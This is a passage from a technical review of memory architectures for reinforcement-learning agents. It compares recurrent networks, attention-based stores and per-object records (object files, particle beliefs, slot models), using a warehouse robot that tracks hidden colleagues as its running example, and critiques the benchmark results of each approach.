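POBAX gives a better test of whether the form of the recurrence matters. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, replaced the GRU in its recurrent agent with a network whose recurrent matrix preserves the length of the state vector however many times it is applied. In a 75-cell T-maze, where the agent only has to remember one bit, the two networks did about equally well. In RockSample, where a rover must combine repeated noisy readings to judge which rocks are worth collecting, the new network earned roughly twice the GRU's return on the smaller map. This again suggests that remembering a fact is easier than revising one. However, the comparison used only five seeds, and the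 new network trained on longer stretches of experience, 256 steps per update.

A performance gap between an agent with partial observations and a ceiling agent given more information can show that remembering hidden agents helps only if the added information covers those agents. POBAX includes a version of Crafter, a survival game in which enemies can leave the screen, and Tao and colleagues list it partly as a tracking task. But they created its gap by cropping the player's inventory out of the image and restoring it for the ceiling agent. The gap therefore shows that remembering the inventory helps, but not that remembering off-screen enemies does.

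The same method could test how much memory helps in the warehouse. One robot would see only the current camera image, and a second would also receive the true position of every hidden colleague. A third could receive the image and each colleague's last seen position, left unchanged while that colleague is hidden. The third robot's improvement over the first would measure how much it helps to remember positions in that building, and the gap between the third and the second would be the most that updating those positions could add.

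## The view that the past should be stored and looked up

A recurrent agent has to choose what to keep from each observation as it arrives, and it tends to drop whatever did not affect reward in training. Suppose a robot passes a colleague carrying a ladder, and ten minutes later a dispatcher sends it to "the person with the ladder". A recurrent agent's memory vector probably holds no trace of the ladder, but a robot that stored the image, or a detailed encoding of it, can search for the ladder when the request arrives.

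Another argument for a store is that it keeps an old glimpse unchanged and returns it in one read, whereas a recurrent network has to carry that glimpse through every later update. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, give both reasons for preferring attention, the lookup operation inside transformers. Attention avoids squeezing the whole past into a fixed-size vector, and its gradients do not shrink with every step back.

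### How a lookup works

The store is a table with one row per past step. To read it, the agent's network first computes a query k from its present state. It then compares the query with each row's key K_j, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the rows' contents V_j:

$$c_j = \frac{k\cdot K_j}{|k|\,|K_j|}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(\beta c_j)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta c_i)}, \qquad m = \sum_j w_j V_j$$

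The network also computes the number β, which sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the best match. In some designs the whole row serves as both key and content. A transformer learns to compute a separate key and content for each row, and it usually compares vectors without dividing by their lengths.

Suppose an encoder reduces a person's appearance to two numbers, and someone with appearance (0.8, 0.6) has just stepped out from behind the shelf. The robot has three stored frames. The letters identify the people in these frames for the reader, but the robot has no names for them.

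| Frame | Person | Appearance (key) | Position along shelf (content) | Similarity | Weight, β = 10 | Weight, β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 m | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 31 | B | (1, 0) | 9 m | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 40 | C | (0, 1) | 6 m | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With β = 30, the read returns 2.1 m, which is close to where the robot last saw A. With β = 10, it returns 3.2 m, where the robot has never seen anybody, because a soft lookup blends its matches, which here are the positions of two people.

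Appearance alone also can't pick out the *last* sighting. If frame 5 had shown A at 0 m, looking the same, frames 5 and 12 would share the weight equally and the read would return about 1 m. The rows therefore need some mark of time, and the network has to learn during training to prefer recent matches. Transformers usually mark time by encoding how many steps back each row lies.

### What to write into the store

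A store is only useful if its rows contain what later queries need. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) compares three agents. The first uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a gated recurrent network with three gates to the GRU's two, and the second adds a searchable store to the LSTM. Both learn entirely from reward. In the third agent, MERLIN, a separate predictor determines what is stored. At each step, the predictor compresses about 10,000 numbers of sensory input into a vector of about 100, from which it must reconstruct the input and predict future reward. MERLIN then adds that vector to the store as a new row.

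MERLIN learned an optimal strategy for the children's game Memory, played with eight pairs of cards face down on a 4 × 4 grid. When it turned up a card whose match it had seen before, it read the memory row from that earlier moment and flipped the match on the next step. Neither the LSTM agent nor the agent with a store trained on reward solved the game. So adding a store was not enough. The agent also had to store the right information, and reward was a poor training signal for learning what to store.

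Another of their tasks tests the ladder argument almost directly. The agent first collects apples in a T-shaped maze with a different object in each arm, neither of which is worth anything yet. It then collects more apples in an unrelated corridor before returning to the maze, where doors now close off both arms. There it finds one of the two objects in a glass case and gets a single chance to choose the arm that holds its match. MERLIN learned to choose correctly, while the agents trained on reward alone picked at random. MERLIN's training carried gradients back only 20 steps (1.3 seconds), and the corridor phase lasted longer than that, so no learning signal from the choice could have reached the first sight of the object. The predictor had stored the object because reconstructing the image required it.

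MERLIN also updates old rows. The second half of each row accumulates a discounted sum of the vectors from later steps, so the row for "colleague disappears to the left" would eventually include where the colleague came out. In a task where the agent had to find out which objects were good to eat, a simple classifier could predict an object's value with 93% accuracy from the second half of the row written when the agent first approached that object.

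The compression still involves some choice in advance. Wayne and colleagues had to balance the predictor's two goals, because the vectors became insensitive to reward when reward prediction had too little weight, and insensitive to everything else when it had too much.

### Making attention trainable

MERLIN used a lookup to help a recurrent network. A transformer needs no recurrence, but early attempts to use one in reinforcement learning mostly failed. Parisotto and colleagues trained agents with several kinds of memory on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in 3D scenes, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and a human gets 100. A standard transformer with a cache of past steps scored 5.0, compared with 99.3 for an LSTM.

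Parisotto and colleagues moved the normalisation step in each transformer block off the main path, so that the current observation could pass from input to output unaltered. They also replaced the addition at the end of each sub-block with a gate like the GRU's, and set it to start almost closed. They reason that an agent has to learn to walk before it can use a memory of where it has walked. With these changes, the network at first acts on what it currently sees, and it starts to use its memory during training as memory becomes useful.

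The first change alone raised the score to 107.0, and both together raised it to 117.6. MERLIN had reached 115.2 after ten times as much experience. The new agent, the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), had 66.4 million parameters to the LSTM's 9.25 million, but size alone does not explain the gain. A thinner version with 22.4 million parameters still scored 111.5, while the standard transformer that failed was larger than that, at 28.6 million.

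The agent in *Working Memory Graphs* (Loynd, Fernandez and colleagues, 2019) stores far fewer rows. It keeps a short buffer of vectors called Memos. At each step it attends to the Memos and the current observation, writes one new Memo from the result and drops the oldest. A Memo stays unchanged until it is dropped, but the agent can copy its content into a newer one first. Information can therefore last for many steps while being copied only a few times. In the paper's example, an observation reaches a decision seven steps later through three passes of the network, where a GRU needs eight.

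They tested this on a puzzle called Pathfinding. On odd steps the agent sees a link between two random patterns, and on even steps it must say whether a chain of links leads from one given pattern to another. Answering may require combining three or more observations. After training on 12-step episodes, each agent played 24-step ones. A version that attended to the full history earned 95.3% of the possible reward, the Memo agent 93.9% and a GRU 84.4%, averaged over 100 training runs each. In another test with only six Memos, enough for half of a 12-step episode, the Memo agent beat both the GRU and a version given the last six observations. It must have been carrying older facts forward, so the design is partly a store and partly a recurrent state.

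Working Memory Graphs can also take in an observation as a set of vectors, one per visible object, with its type, colour and position. But once an object leaves view, anything the agent remembers about it is in Memos, which each describe a moment rather than a particular object.

### Finding one event among many

As the store grows, so does the number of wrong rows that compete for weight. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, address this with Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM). It cuts the past into chunks of fixed length, such as 16 steps, and labels each chunk with the average of its rows. A read has two stages. The query is first compared with the labels to give each chunk i a relevance R_i. The agent then attends in detail only within the k most relevant chunks and adds up the results:

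$$R = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q(x)\cdot S\big), \qquad m = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k} R_i\;\mathrm{Attention}(x, C_i)$$

Here x is the current input, Q is a learned projection that makes the query, S is the labels, and C_i is the rows of chunk i. With N chunks of C rows each, the lookup takes on the order of N + kC comparisons instead of NC. For 1,600 stored steps in chunks of 16, with k = 8, that is 228 comparisons instead of 1,600.

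One of their tasks resembles the warehouse more closely than any other in this line of work. The agent is fixed in place in a 3D room, facing three identical boxes. An object jumps out of one box and drops back inside three times. After a delay of 0, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, the next box does the same with a different object, and then the third. The lids close. The agent, now free to move, is told to "look backward" and earns a reward of 0.3 for turning until the boxes are out of view. It then gets an instruction such as "go to the box containing the duck" and earns 1 if it picks the right box, which a random guess would do one time in three.

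Lampinen and colleagues compared HCAM with an LSTM and a gated transformer like the one Parisotto and colleagues built. The table gives the percentage of correct choices at the end of training, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Condition | HCAM | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, trained on mixed delays | 96.7 ± 0.9 | 82.2 ± 28.7 | 33.2 ± 6.6 |
| 30-second delays, trained on mixed delays | 91.7 ± 8.3 | 46.1 ± 20.0 | 34.8 ± 5.5 |
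| 30-second delays, trained on those only | 82.9 ± 16.4 | 31.1 ± 0.6 | not run |

The LSTM never did better than chance, even without delays. The transformer usually learned the short version but mostly failed to learn the long one. HCAM learned both, and could learn the long version without training on shorter ones.

A second task suggests that the transformer fails at least partly because it cannot find the relevant frames, even when it still has them. The agent watches up to eight dancers perform in turn and must then go to the one who did a named dance. With eight dances and short pauses, HCAM chose correctly 98% of the time, the transformer 66% and the LSTM 25%, although the whole episode fitted inside the transformer's attention window. Restricting the transformer to its 16 best-matching single steps did not close the gap. No single step identifies a dance, so it helps to retrieve a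 continuous stretch of time, as it would when recognising a colleague by gait.

Like MERLIN, HCAM was trained on more than reward. No gradient passes into its memory store during training, so Lampinen and colleagues also trained all their agents to reconstruct what they saw and heard. Without this reconstruction training, HCAM did little better than chance on the dances.

### A last sighting is not a present position

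Because the objects in the boxes stay where they are, remembering the last sighting is a perfect strategy in that task. The result is strong evidence for retention but no evidence for updating.

For the colleague behind the shelf, the store returns something like "2 m along, walking left, 25 steps ago". The layers that use this result still have to learn how the colleague moves, as in a recurrent network, and redo the whole calculation at every step because the stored row never changes.

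Views of an empty place are also awkward to retrieve from the store. Suppose the robot saw the colleague in cell 2 and later looked there again and found nobody. A query built from the colleague's appearance retrieves the first stored frame but gives almost no weight to the second, which looks nothing like the colleague. To use the second frame, the agent has to make a separate query about the place.

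### When records contradict each other

An append-only store keeps every version of a fact. If the robot saw A at the packing bench in the morning and at the loading door at noon, both records match a query for A. *TEPA*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents, defines such a conflict as two records that share a key, such as "where A is", but have incompatible values. One key failure it identifies is that, after a reversal, an agent with append-only memory can do worse than one with no memory.

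Marking the old row as out of date may not be enough. *STALE* (2026) tested language-model assistants on 400 scenarios with conflicting information and found that a model could recognise that a memory was outdated without acting on the newer fact. *Belief Memory* (2026) stores several candidate conclusions for each attribute, each with a probability, whereas most such stores hold one fixed conclusion. It merges new evidence by a "noisy-OR" rule, so two independent observations that each support a candidate at 0.6 combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. This is closer to a belief state, but the rule by itself can only raise a candidate's probability, and seeing an empty cell should lower it.

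*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct test for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its benchmark, Endless T-Maze, joins T-mazes end to end, and each corridor opens with a new cue that cancels the previous one. With a single corridor, the agent only has to retain the cue, but with more it also has to update its memory. An agent that guesses has a 1/2ⁿ chance of making every turn correctly in a maze with n corridors.

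They compared an LSTM, the GTrXL, a network without memory and two "structured" memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps traces that decay exponentially, and Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) keeps a matrix whose entries it strengthens or weakens at each step. These are success rates over ten runs for corridors of up to 10 cells:

| Corridors | LSTM | GTrXL | SHM | FFM | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
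| 1, fixed length | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3, fixed length | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 10, fixed length | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 1, random length | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 3, random length | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10, random length | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LSTM revised its memory in nearly every setting. FFM and SHM could do so when all corridors had the same length, but with random lengths they could keep one cue but not replace it. Among recurrent networks, the LSTM generalised best and the version without gates worst. Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that a learned way to forget is what matters.

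These results are weaker evidence against lookups than they appear. The GTrXL is the only searchable store among the five, and it also failed the one-corridor task, where there is nothing to revise. Whatever caused that failure (Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect the sparse reward) could also explain its results in the other rows. In one setting left out of the table, with ten fixed corridors of 5 cells, it succeeded 61% of the time, which it could not have done without replacing cues.

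The agents also made different numbers of gradient updates, though each had two million steps of experience. By the listed settings, the LSTM made about 39,000 updates, the GTrXL about 2,900 and the two structured memories about 1,500 each. Shchendrigin and colleagues tuned each agent separately, so these settings may be reasonable for each, but the results could well be closer if all the agents made the same number of updates.

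Their other task, Color-Cubes, is more like tracking people. Three coloured cubes stand on a 5 × 5 grid, and the agent must visit one after another by colour. Occasionally a cube jumps to another cell. In the hardest version, the agent then sees where all the cubes are but not their colours, and has to work out which one moved, which is a small data association problem. Every agent scored zero on this version and on the middle one, which does show the colours after a jump. The benchmark therefore can't be used to compare how well different kinds of memory keep track of moving individuals.

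### The cost of keeping everything

A full-history transformer with three layers of width 256 stores about 6 KB per step. A robot taking five images a second would accumulate 144,000 steps, or almost 900 MB, over an eight-hour shift, and the network would read everything stored so far at every decision. HCAM would cut the comparisons per layer to about 9,100, but it still stores every step, and the number of chunk labels still grows through the shift. Lampinen and colleagues considered storage feasible up to tens of thousands of steps on 2021 hardware, and this robot takes ten thousand steps in 33 minutes.

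Wang, Xue and colleagues proposed a compromise, Recurrent Summary Memory, in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (October 2026). The agent attends to a buffer that stores up to 32 recent steps exactly and to a summary of four vectors. When the buffer is full, the network replaces the summary with a new one computed from the old summary and the buffer, then empties the buffer. The memory takes 249.9 KB however long the agent runs.

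They trained agents on tasks of at most 500 steps, then ran them for 4,000 steps with frozen weights. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door, and it can learn their positions. In MazeRunner, it reaches goals in a maze where the controls are scrambled. The figures are doors or goals per 500 steps.

| Measure | Recurrent summary | Full history | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
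| Doors, first 500 steps | 29.1 | 27.4 | 29.6 |
| Doors, last 500 of 4,000 | 46.0 | 28.2 | 40.6 |
| Doors, after the room changes | 9.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Goals, last 500 of 4,000 | 26.6 | 0.8 | 19.1 |
| Goals, in the fourth new maze | 23.0 | 0.4 | 16.1 |
| Memory after 4,000 steps | 249.9 KB | 24.58 MB | 3.1 KB |

The three performed similarly over the training length. On the long runs, the transformer with the full history fell behind, and its performance collapsed on the maze, while a GRU with 3.1 KB of state still performed well. The transformer also declined when Wang, Xue and colleagues wiped its memory at every new attempt on the maze, so interference from old records may not explain the failure. The histories were also far longer than those in training, so part of the failure may come from the transformer's handling of unfamiliar lengths.

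The agent does use its summary. When its summary of one room was replaced with one from another room, the agent tended to go first on its next attempt to where the key had been in the other room. Compression lost little information on a card-counting task, where the agent correctly answered 98.6% of questions about cards that had left the buffer, against 99.8% with the full history.

This is a convincing answer to the objection about computing resources for the deployed agent. Training still takes a lot of computation, because each update replays whole tasks and carries gradients back through every rewrite. Revision also remains hard. After a change of room, the agent recovered in only about a third of layouts. The summary also forces the network to choose what to keep every 32 steps, or about every six seconds for the warehouse robot, whereas the store had postponed that choice. The network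 will therefore remember the colleague's ladder only if remembering ladders was useful in training.

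## The view that each agent needs its own record

Suppose A and B are both behind the shelf, and the dispatcher radios that A has gone home. The robot should stop expecting A but keep expecting B. If its memory is one recurrent vector, the same numbers encode what it knows about both people, so its network must have learned an update that erases the information about A and keeps the information about B. If it stores past frames, no row represents A, and many rows show both people. If it keeps one record per person, it only has to close A's record.

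Advocates of separate records argue that a single image cannot show that an individual is the same one seen before, because identity relates a current sighting to an earlier one. A memory therefore needs something that represents the earlier individual while it is out of view, and an explicit step for data association, which matches new observations to remembered individuals. A recurrent network or a transformer might learn both from reward, but advocates think the designer should build them in.

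Separate records also have practical advantages. One network can update all of them, so what it learns about how one worker walks also applies to another who starts next week. Separate records also make it easier to count the people behind a shelf. The system can count the open records marked as hidden, whereas getting this number from a recurrent state that decays is awkward.

### Object files

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs set out the idea in *The reviewing of object files* (1992). *Perceived Object Continuity and Spontaneous Retrieval of Features from an Inhibited Object* summarises the theory. When a person encounters an object, their visual system opens an object file, a temporary record of that object's features. When they later attend to an object, the visual system automatically reviews the existing files. If the object seems to be a continuation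 of an earlier one, the person can recall the earlier one's features without trying.

According to *Prediction processes during multiple object tracking (MOT)*, object files hold surface features, such as shape and texture, and information about place and time. People can use either kind to follow an object through a brief occlusion, depending on which is available and reliable. Both are useful for tracking the two look-alikes behind the shelf, because an observer soon can't tell them apart by position but can still use gait.

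Singh, Peri and colleagues (2021), in *Structured World Belief for Reinforcement Learning in POMDP*, built object files into a world model. Each file has four fields:

- an identity number, which is empty until the file takes on an object;
- a visibility flag, which is 1 if the object is in view and 0 if not;
- the object's current state, including its position, velocity, size and appearance;
- a recurrent state that summarises the object's history.

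The recurrent vector is therefore still there, but each object has its own.

The visibility flag fixes a fault in earlier models. G-SWM, an object-centric world model from 2020, learned by reconstructing the images it saw. A hidden object contributes nothing to an image, so training did not penalize the model for deleting the object's file. When the object came back, the model treated it as new and opened another file. Singh and colleagues separate existence from visibility. When an object goes out of view, its flag changes to 0 and its file keeps the other three fields.

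### Matching files to the new image

At each step, an encoder divides the new image into M slots, which describe what is in view at that moment. The model adds a *null slot*, a vector of zeros that a file can choose when none of the visible objects is its own. Each file n then gets a probability of matching each slot m:

$$e_m = \sum_{n} f(s_n, u_m), \qquad q_{n,m} = \mathrm{softmax}_m\; g(s_n, u_m, e_m)$$

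Here s_n is the file from the previous step, u_m is the slot, and f and g are learned networks. The sum e_m gives each file information about how all the files relate to slot m. Without it, the model would compare each file with the slot separately, so if one person in uniform steps out from behind the shelf, it could match that person to both A's file and B's.

When Singh and colleagues removed the sum, the count of missed objects in their tracking task rose from 0.27 to 17.3, and the count of identity switches rose from 0.07 to 0.81. Even with the sum, the competition is soft, because each file draws its match separately, so two files can draw the same slot.

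This step covers the options in data association. If a file matches the null slot, the model treats its object as still hidden, and if an empty file matches a real slot, the model records a new agent. The model also searches the whole image, whereas earlier object-centric trackers searched only near an object's last position and so would miss a colleague who disappeared at the left end of the shelf and reappeared at the right.

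Once a file has matched a slot, the model crops the image around it, encodes the crop and uses it to set the visibility flag v. It then draws the object's new state z from

$$q(z \mid s, x)^{\,v}\; p(z \mid s)^{\,1-v},$$

where s is the previous files and x is the image. If v = 1, only the left factor remains, and the model infers the state from the image. If v = 0, only the right factor remains. This is the dynamics prior, a learned prediction of how objects move. Singh and colleagues call this *imagination*. It is the separate prediction step that an ordinary recurrent network lacks, and the model can run it for one object while it watches the others. The prior also takes the other files into account, so a hidden object can collide with a visible one. In one of their examples, the model correctly predicts such a collision.

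### Several versions of the scene

One set of files is only one hypothesis, so the model keeps K particles, each with a full set of files and a weight. Matches and imagined movements are random draws, which makes the particles differ. After each image, the model updates the weight of particle k:

$$w^k_t \;\propto\; w^k_{t-1}\; p(x_t \mid z^k_t)\; \prod_{n} w^{\text{file}}_n\, w^{\text{ID}}_n\, w^{\text{match}}_n$$

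The factor p(x | z) measures how well the particle's files explain the image. Each of the other factors is a ratio of a choice's prior probability, before the image is observed, to the probability with which the network made that choice. The ratios prevent a particle from being favoured merely because the network had a high probability of proposing its contents. For matches, the numerator is the same for every slot, so the prior does not favour objects that return near where they vanished.

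The model then *resamples* by drawing K new particles from the old ones, mostly in proportion to their weights, so that likely particles multiply and unlikely ones tend to disappear. Singh and colleagues mix in an equal chance for every particle, which gives unlikely ones a somewhat better chance of surviving, and correct the weights afterwards.

Without labels for the correct matches, training adjusts the encoder, the matching and the dynamics together to raise the logarithm of the summed weights. A match that helps explain the images raises those weights, so training favours it.

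In principle, these weights can also account for an empty view, because the file ratio includes the probability that the object would be visible. If the model has learned that people on open floor are visible 95% of the time, a particle that places an unseen person there should lose about 95% of its weight when nobody appears in the camera's view. But in Singh and colleagues' environments, objects vanish for random periods wherever they are, so the model had little chance to learn how visibility depends on location.

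### An enemy disappears and returns

Singh and colleagues give an example from their game 3D Food Chase, in which the agent chases food and avoids two enemies that move along lanes. One file tracks a black pyramid, which is one of the enemies. When the pyramid disappears, its file matches the null slot and the visibility flag drops to 0. The file keeps its identity number and history, and the dynamics prior moves its position forward. Where the pyramid could have changed lanes, its predicted path splits, with some particles following one route and some the other.

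When the pyramid reappears, most of the belief matches it to its own file again, but one particle matches it to a different file. For that particle to be right, the other file's object would have to turn into a black pyramid in a new place within a single step, which the dynamics prior makes improbable. If that object is also in view, it has no file in this particle, so the particle also fits the image poorly.

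Suppose one of ten equally weighted particles contains the mistake, and the evidence is 20 times as likely under each of the others. The mistaken particle's share falls from 10% to 1/181, or about 0.6%. If the model draws the next ten particles strictly by weight, it drops the mistake about 95% of the time. The remaining particles then assign the pyramid to its old file, with its identity and history intact. A model with a single particle could not undo such a mistake.

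Multiple-hypothesis tracking also keeps several possible explanations, but it extends them systematically, while this model samples them and can miss some. If a hidden agent takes a particular exit with probability 0.1, the chance that no particle sends it there is 90% with one particle, 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. Each particle also has to sample an outcome for every hidden agent at once. If three hidden agents each independently have a one-in-ten chance of taking their least likely exit, the chance that at least one of thirty particles has all three doing so is only about 3%.

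### What Structured World Belief achieved

Singh and colleagues compared their model with G-SWM and AESMC. G-SWM has object files but only one hypothesis, and it deletes the files of hidden objects. AESMC keeps many particles, but each describes the whole scene with a single vector instead of object files. They also ran their own model with one particle, so that it kept permanent files but had only one hypothesis. They report that objects can be hidden for 25 to 40 steps in every environment, although their appendix gives 15 to 20 steps for the main tracking task and 10 to 25 for 3D Food Chase.

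The tracking task used sprites that change colour every five steps and choose at random between branching paths. The model made fewer tracking errors, including false detections, misses and identity switches, with ten particles than with three or one. G-SWM often deleted an object's file and then had to open a new one for the same object.

In another test, models trained with at most two sprites had to track up to four. Structured World Belief's log-likelihood for the sprites' true positions rose from −39 with ten particles to −23 with twenty and −16 with thirty. G-SWM scored −993, but this exaggerates its weakness, because the scoring assigned a random position to every object without a file.

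To plan, an agent simulated futures with random actions, then took the first action from the group with the best average reward. Every model got the same number of simulated futures. The table gives total rewards.

| World model | Particles | 2D Maze | 3D Food Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | – | −5.69 ± 2.13 | −3.39 ± 5.58 |
| Unstructured belief (AESMC) | 10 | −3.52 ± 1.23 | 3.71 ± 8.32 |
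| Unstructured belief (AESMC) | 30 | −2.37 ± 2.58 | 5.10 ± 7.83 |
| Structured World Belief | 1 | −2.71 ± 1.53 | 8.69 ± 9.81 |
| Structured World Belief | 10 | −2.15 ± 2.02 | 10.88 ± 9.90 |
| Structured World Belief | 30 | −1.32 ± 2.30 | 12.13 ± 8.59 |

In 3D Food Chase, one structured particle scored higher than thirty unstructured ones, and thirty structured particles scored higher still. In the maze, a single structured particle did slightly worse than thirty unstructured ones, so separate records alone were not always enough. The spreads are also large compared with the differences in score.

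The scores in 3D Food Chase are a poor measure of how well an agent remembers enemies. It loses 2 points for hitting one but earns 10 for eating the food, or 20 or 30 if the food, the agent or both are invisible at the time. The gains could therefore come mostly from finding hidden food.

Singh and colleagues also trained policies with reinforcement learning. An agent using the unstructured belief learned the sprite game when everything was visible but failed when objects could hide, even though its world model was trained partly on reward. Policies using Structured World Belief, whose world model learned only from random play, did better in all three games even with one particle, and improved with ten. The agent encoded each file with the same network and averaged the results, first over files and then over particles, so the policy didn't receive the files separately.

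The experiments use small synthetic worlds with a handful of simple shapes, and the enemies move at random and don't react to the agent. The results therefore support keeping records of things that move unpredictably while hidden, but the experiments don't test whether the model can predict a colleague who has a purpose or has heard the robot coming.

### A gate for each object

Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, replaced the visibility flag with a learned gate. Their model, Loci-Looped, keeps an appearance code and a position code for each object. At every frame, it mixes the code it observes, P̃, with the code it predicted, P̂:

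$$P = \alpha \tilde P + (1-\alpha)\hat P$$

Loci-Looped has separate gates α for an object's position and appearance codes, and a small network sets both. When a gate is closed, α is exactly zero and the model relies only on its prediction. It therefore keeps updating the object's position, whereas a GRU with a closed gate keeps its old value unchanged.

In the test videos, objects passed behind a screen and stayed hidden for about ten frames on average. Loci-Looped followed 96.6% of the objects it had been tracking until they left the scene. It followed 43.6% when the gate was set by how much of the object was covered, and 7.4% with no gate. Training penalised each gate opening, so the model relied mostly on prediction even for visible objects, which further trained it to handle occlusions.

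The objects in these videos moved in straight lines at constant speed, so their paths were easy to extrapolate. The model also needed an image of the empty background, and it kept only one predicted path for each object. Traub and colleagues say future versions should represent probabilities, especially for cases where an agent acts while hidden.

The model can also keep a record too long. When an object went behind the screen and never came out, the model's prediction error rose, as it should. But the model then tended to represent the object as still behind the screen until the screen fell over. Singh and colleagues don't delete a file just because its object has been hidden for a long time, though they suggest removing the longest-hidden one when the files run out. In a warehouse, that rule could delete the file for a colleague who has spent an hour repairing something behind the shelf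 and keep the file for one who went home five minutes ago.

### Holding the appearance while the position moves

*iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent version of the idea. It builds on SlotContrast, a 2025 model that divides videos into slots without labels. SlotContrast uses slot attention, in which slots compete for image patches and each slot updates itself from the patches it wins. The model rescales each slot's attention to add up to 1, so even a slot that wins almost nothing gets a full update. When an object disappears, its slot therefore fills with whatever is now in the object's place.

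iSEE first measures how strongly a slot attends to its best-matching patches. It divides that *evidence* by the highest value the same slot has reached so far:

$$\hat e_t = \frac{e_t}{\max_{t' < t} e_{t'}}$$

The model marks the object as hidden when this ratio drops below one threshold near the object's last position, and as back when the ratio rises above a higher threshold anywhere in the image. The gap between the thresholds prevents a brief, partial glimpse from ending the hidden interval too soon.

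Each slot has one vector for appearance and another for position. While the object is hidden, the appearance vector stays fixed and a component called the *walker* updates the position vector. The walker starts at the object's last position and moves to similar-looking patches in the next frame. It learns only from where the object reappears.

Paudel and colleagues tested iSEE on LA-CATER, rendered videos in which cones cover a target object and sometimes carry it away. The table shows the results with a static camera as they added components one at a time. "Same slot" is the percentage of occlusions after which the target returned to its previous slot. "Hidden position" is a score out of 100 for how well the model located the target while it was hidden.

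| Model | Same slot | Hidden position |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 32.2 | 6.6 |
| + holding a slot while its object is hidden | 77.6 | 19.6 |
| + separate appearance and position | 71.0 | 6.9 |
| + image features without position information | 82.0 | 30.1 |
| + walker (iSEE) | 86.3 | 80.9 |

Retention (holding the slot) accounted for most of the improvement in re-identification, while updating (the walker) accounted for most of the improvement in hidden position. Splitting appearance from position made both scores worse until Paudel and colleagues also removed position information from the features used to compute the appearance vector.

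For occlusions longer than about four seconds, iSEE returned the target to its slot 77.5% of the time, compared with 23.9% for SlotContrast and 25.4% for Loci-Looped. RAM, a tracker trained with labels for boxes, identities and visibility, reached 88.7%. iSEE's rate dropped to 64.2% when the camera moved, as a robot's camera does. On KITTI, a set of real driving videos, iSEE returned cars to their slots after 48.4% of occlusions, compared with 29.0% for SlotContrast and 87.1% for RAM.

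The walker can track a ball under a moving cone by following the cone. A colleague behind a shelf is harder to track, because the shelf doesn't move and the walker's equation has no term for the direction in which a particular object was heading. The equation includes only a general bias toward some movements over others, learned from all the objects together.

Paudel and colleagues also report that when an object is hidden, its slot can switch to a similar object, or the model can mistake a similar object in view for the hidden one returning. If the slot was on the wrong object when the hidden interval began, it can't follow the right one afterwards. iSEE keeps only one assignment, so it has no alternative to use after such a mistake. Structured World Belief's particles could help, but Singh and colleagues tested them only on simple shapes.

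### Records for robots that move things

*Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot arm an explicit memory for hidden objects. A video tracker assigns each object an identity and recognises it when it reappears. While an object is out of view, one version of the memory, DOOM, keeps its last 3D shape and moves that shape to the object's predicted position. Another version, LOOM, keeps a learned vector for the object and predicts how the robot's actions change that vector.

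Huang and colleagues compared DOOM and LOOM with a transformer that encoded the history in an implicit memory. After an object disappeared, the robot handled one to three other objects, and the models then had to predict relations such as "left of" or "inside". DOOM's F-measure was 0.909, LOOM's 0.878 and the implicit memory's 0.770. These scores included relations between visible objects, and the gap was wider when the robot had to act on hidden ones. On a real robot, DOOM succeeded in 33 of 35 trials and LOOM in 32. Huang and colleagues didn't test the implicit memory on the real robot because it had done poorly in simulation.

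In one trial, the robot put an apple in a pitcher, moved the pitcher and still knew where the apple was. It could work that out from its own action. A colleague moves independently of the robot, so this memory would also need a model of what the colleague intends to do.

### When a policy relies on the records

Good records of each object don't guarantee good decisions. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, November 2025) tests DLPWM, a world model that describes each object with its own vectors for position, size and appearance. DLPWM generally reconstructed images better than DreamerV3, which uses one state for the whole scene, and predicted future images about equally well. But policies trained on DLPWM did worse than those trained on DreamerV3 at lifting a cube with a robot arm, because they learned to reach the cube but struggled to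 grasp and lift it.

Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the cube. The object vectors began to change about ten frames before contact, when the arm was close to the cube. The cube hadn't moved, so its vectors should have stayed the same. A policy that relies on them receives misleading input just when it needs to be precise. If the records of individual people behaved this way, they would become unreliable when two people pass each other, which is also when an identity switch is most likely.

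Ferraro and colleagues measured the changes near contact, but only hypothesize that these changes affect the policy. They also suspect that slots occasionally swap objects, but did not measure this. The policy experiment covered one task with two runs per model. They propose giving the policy a running average of each slot alongside its current value, but have not tested this.

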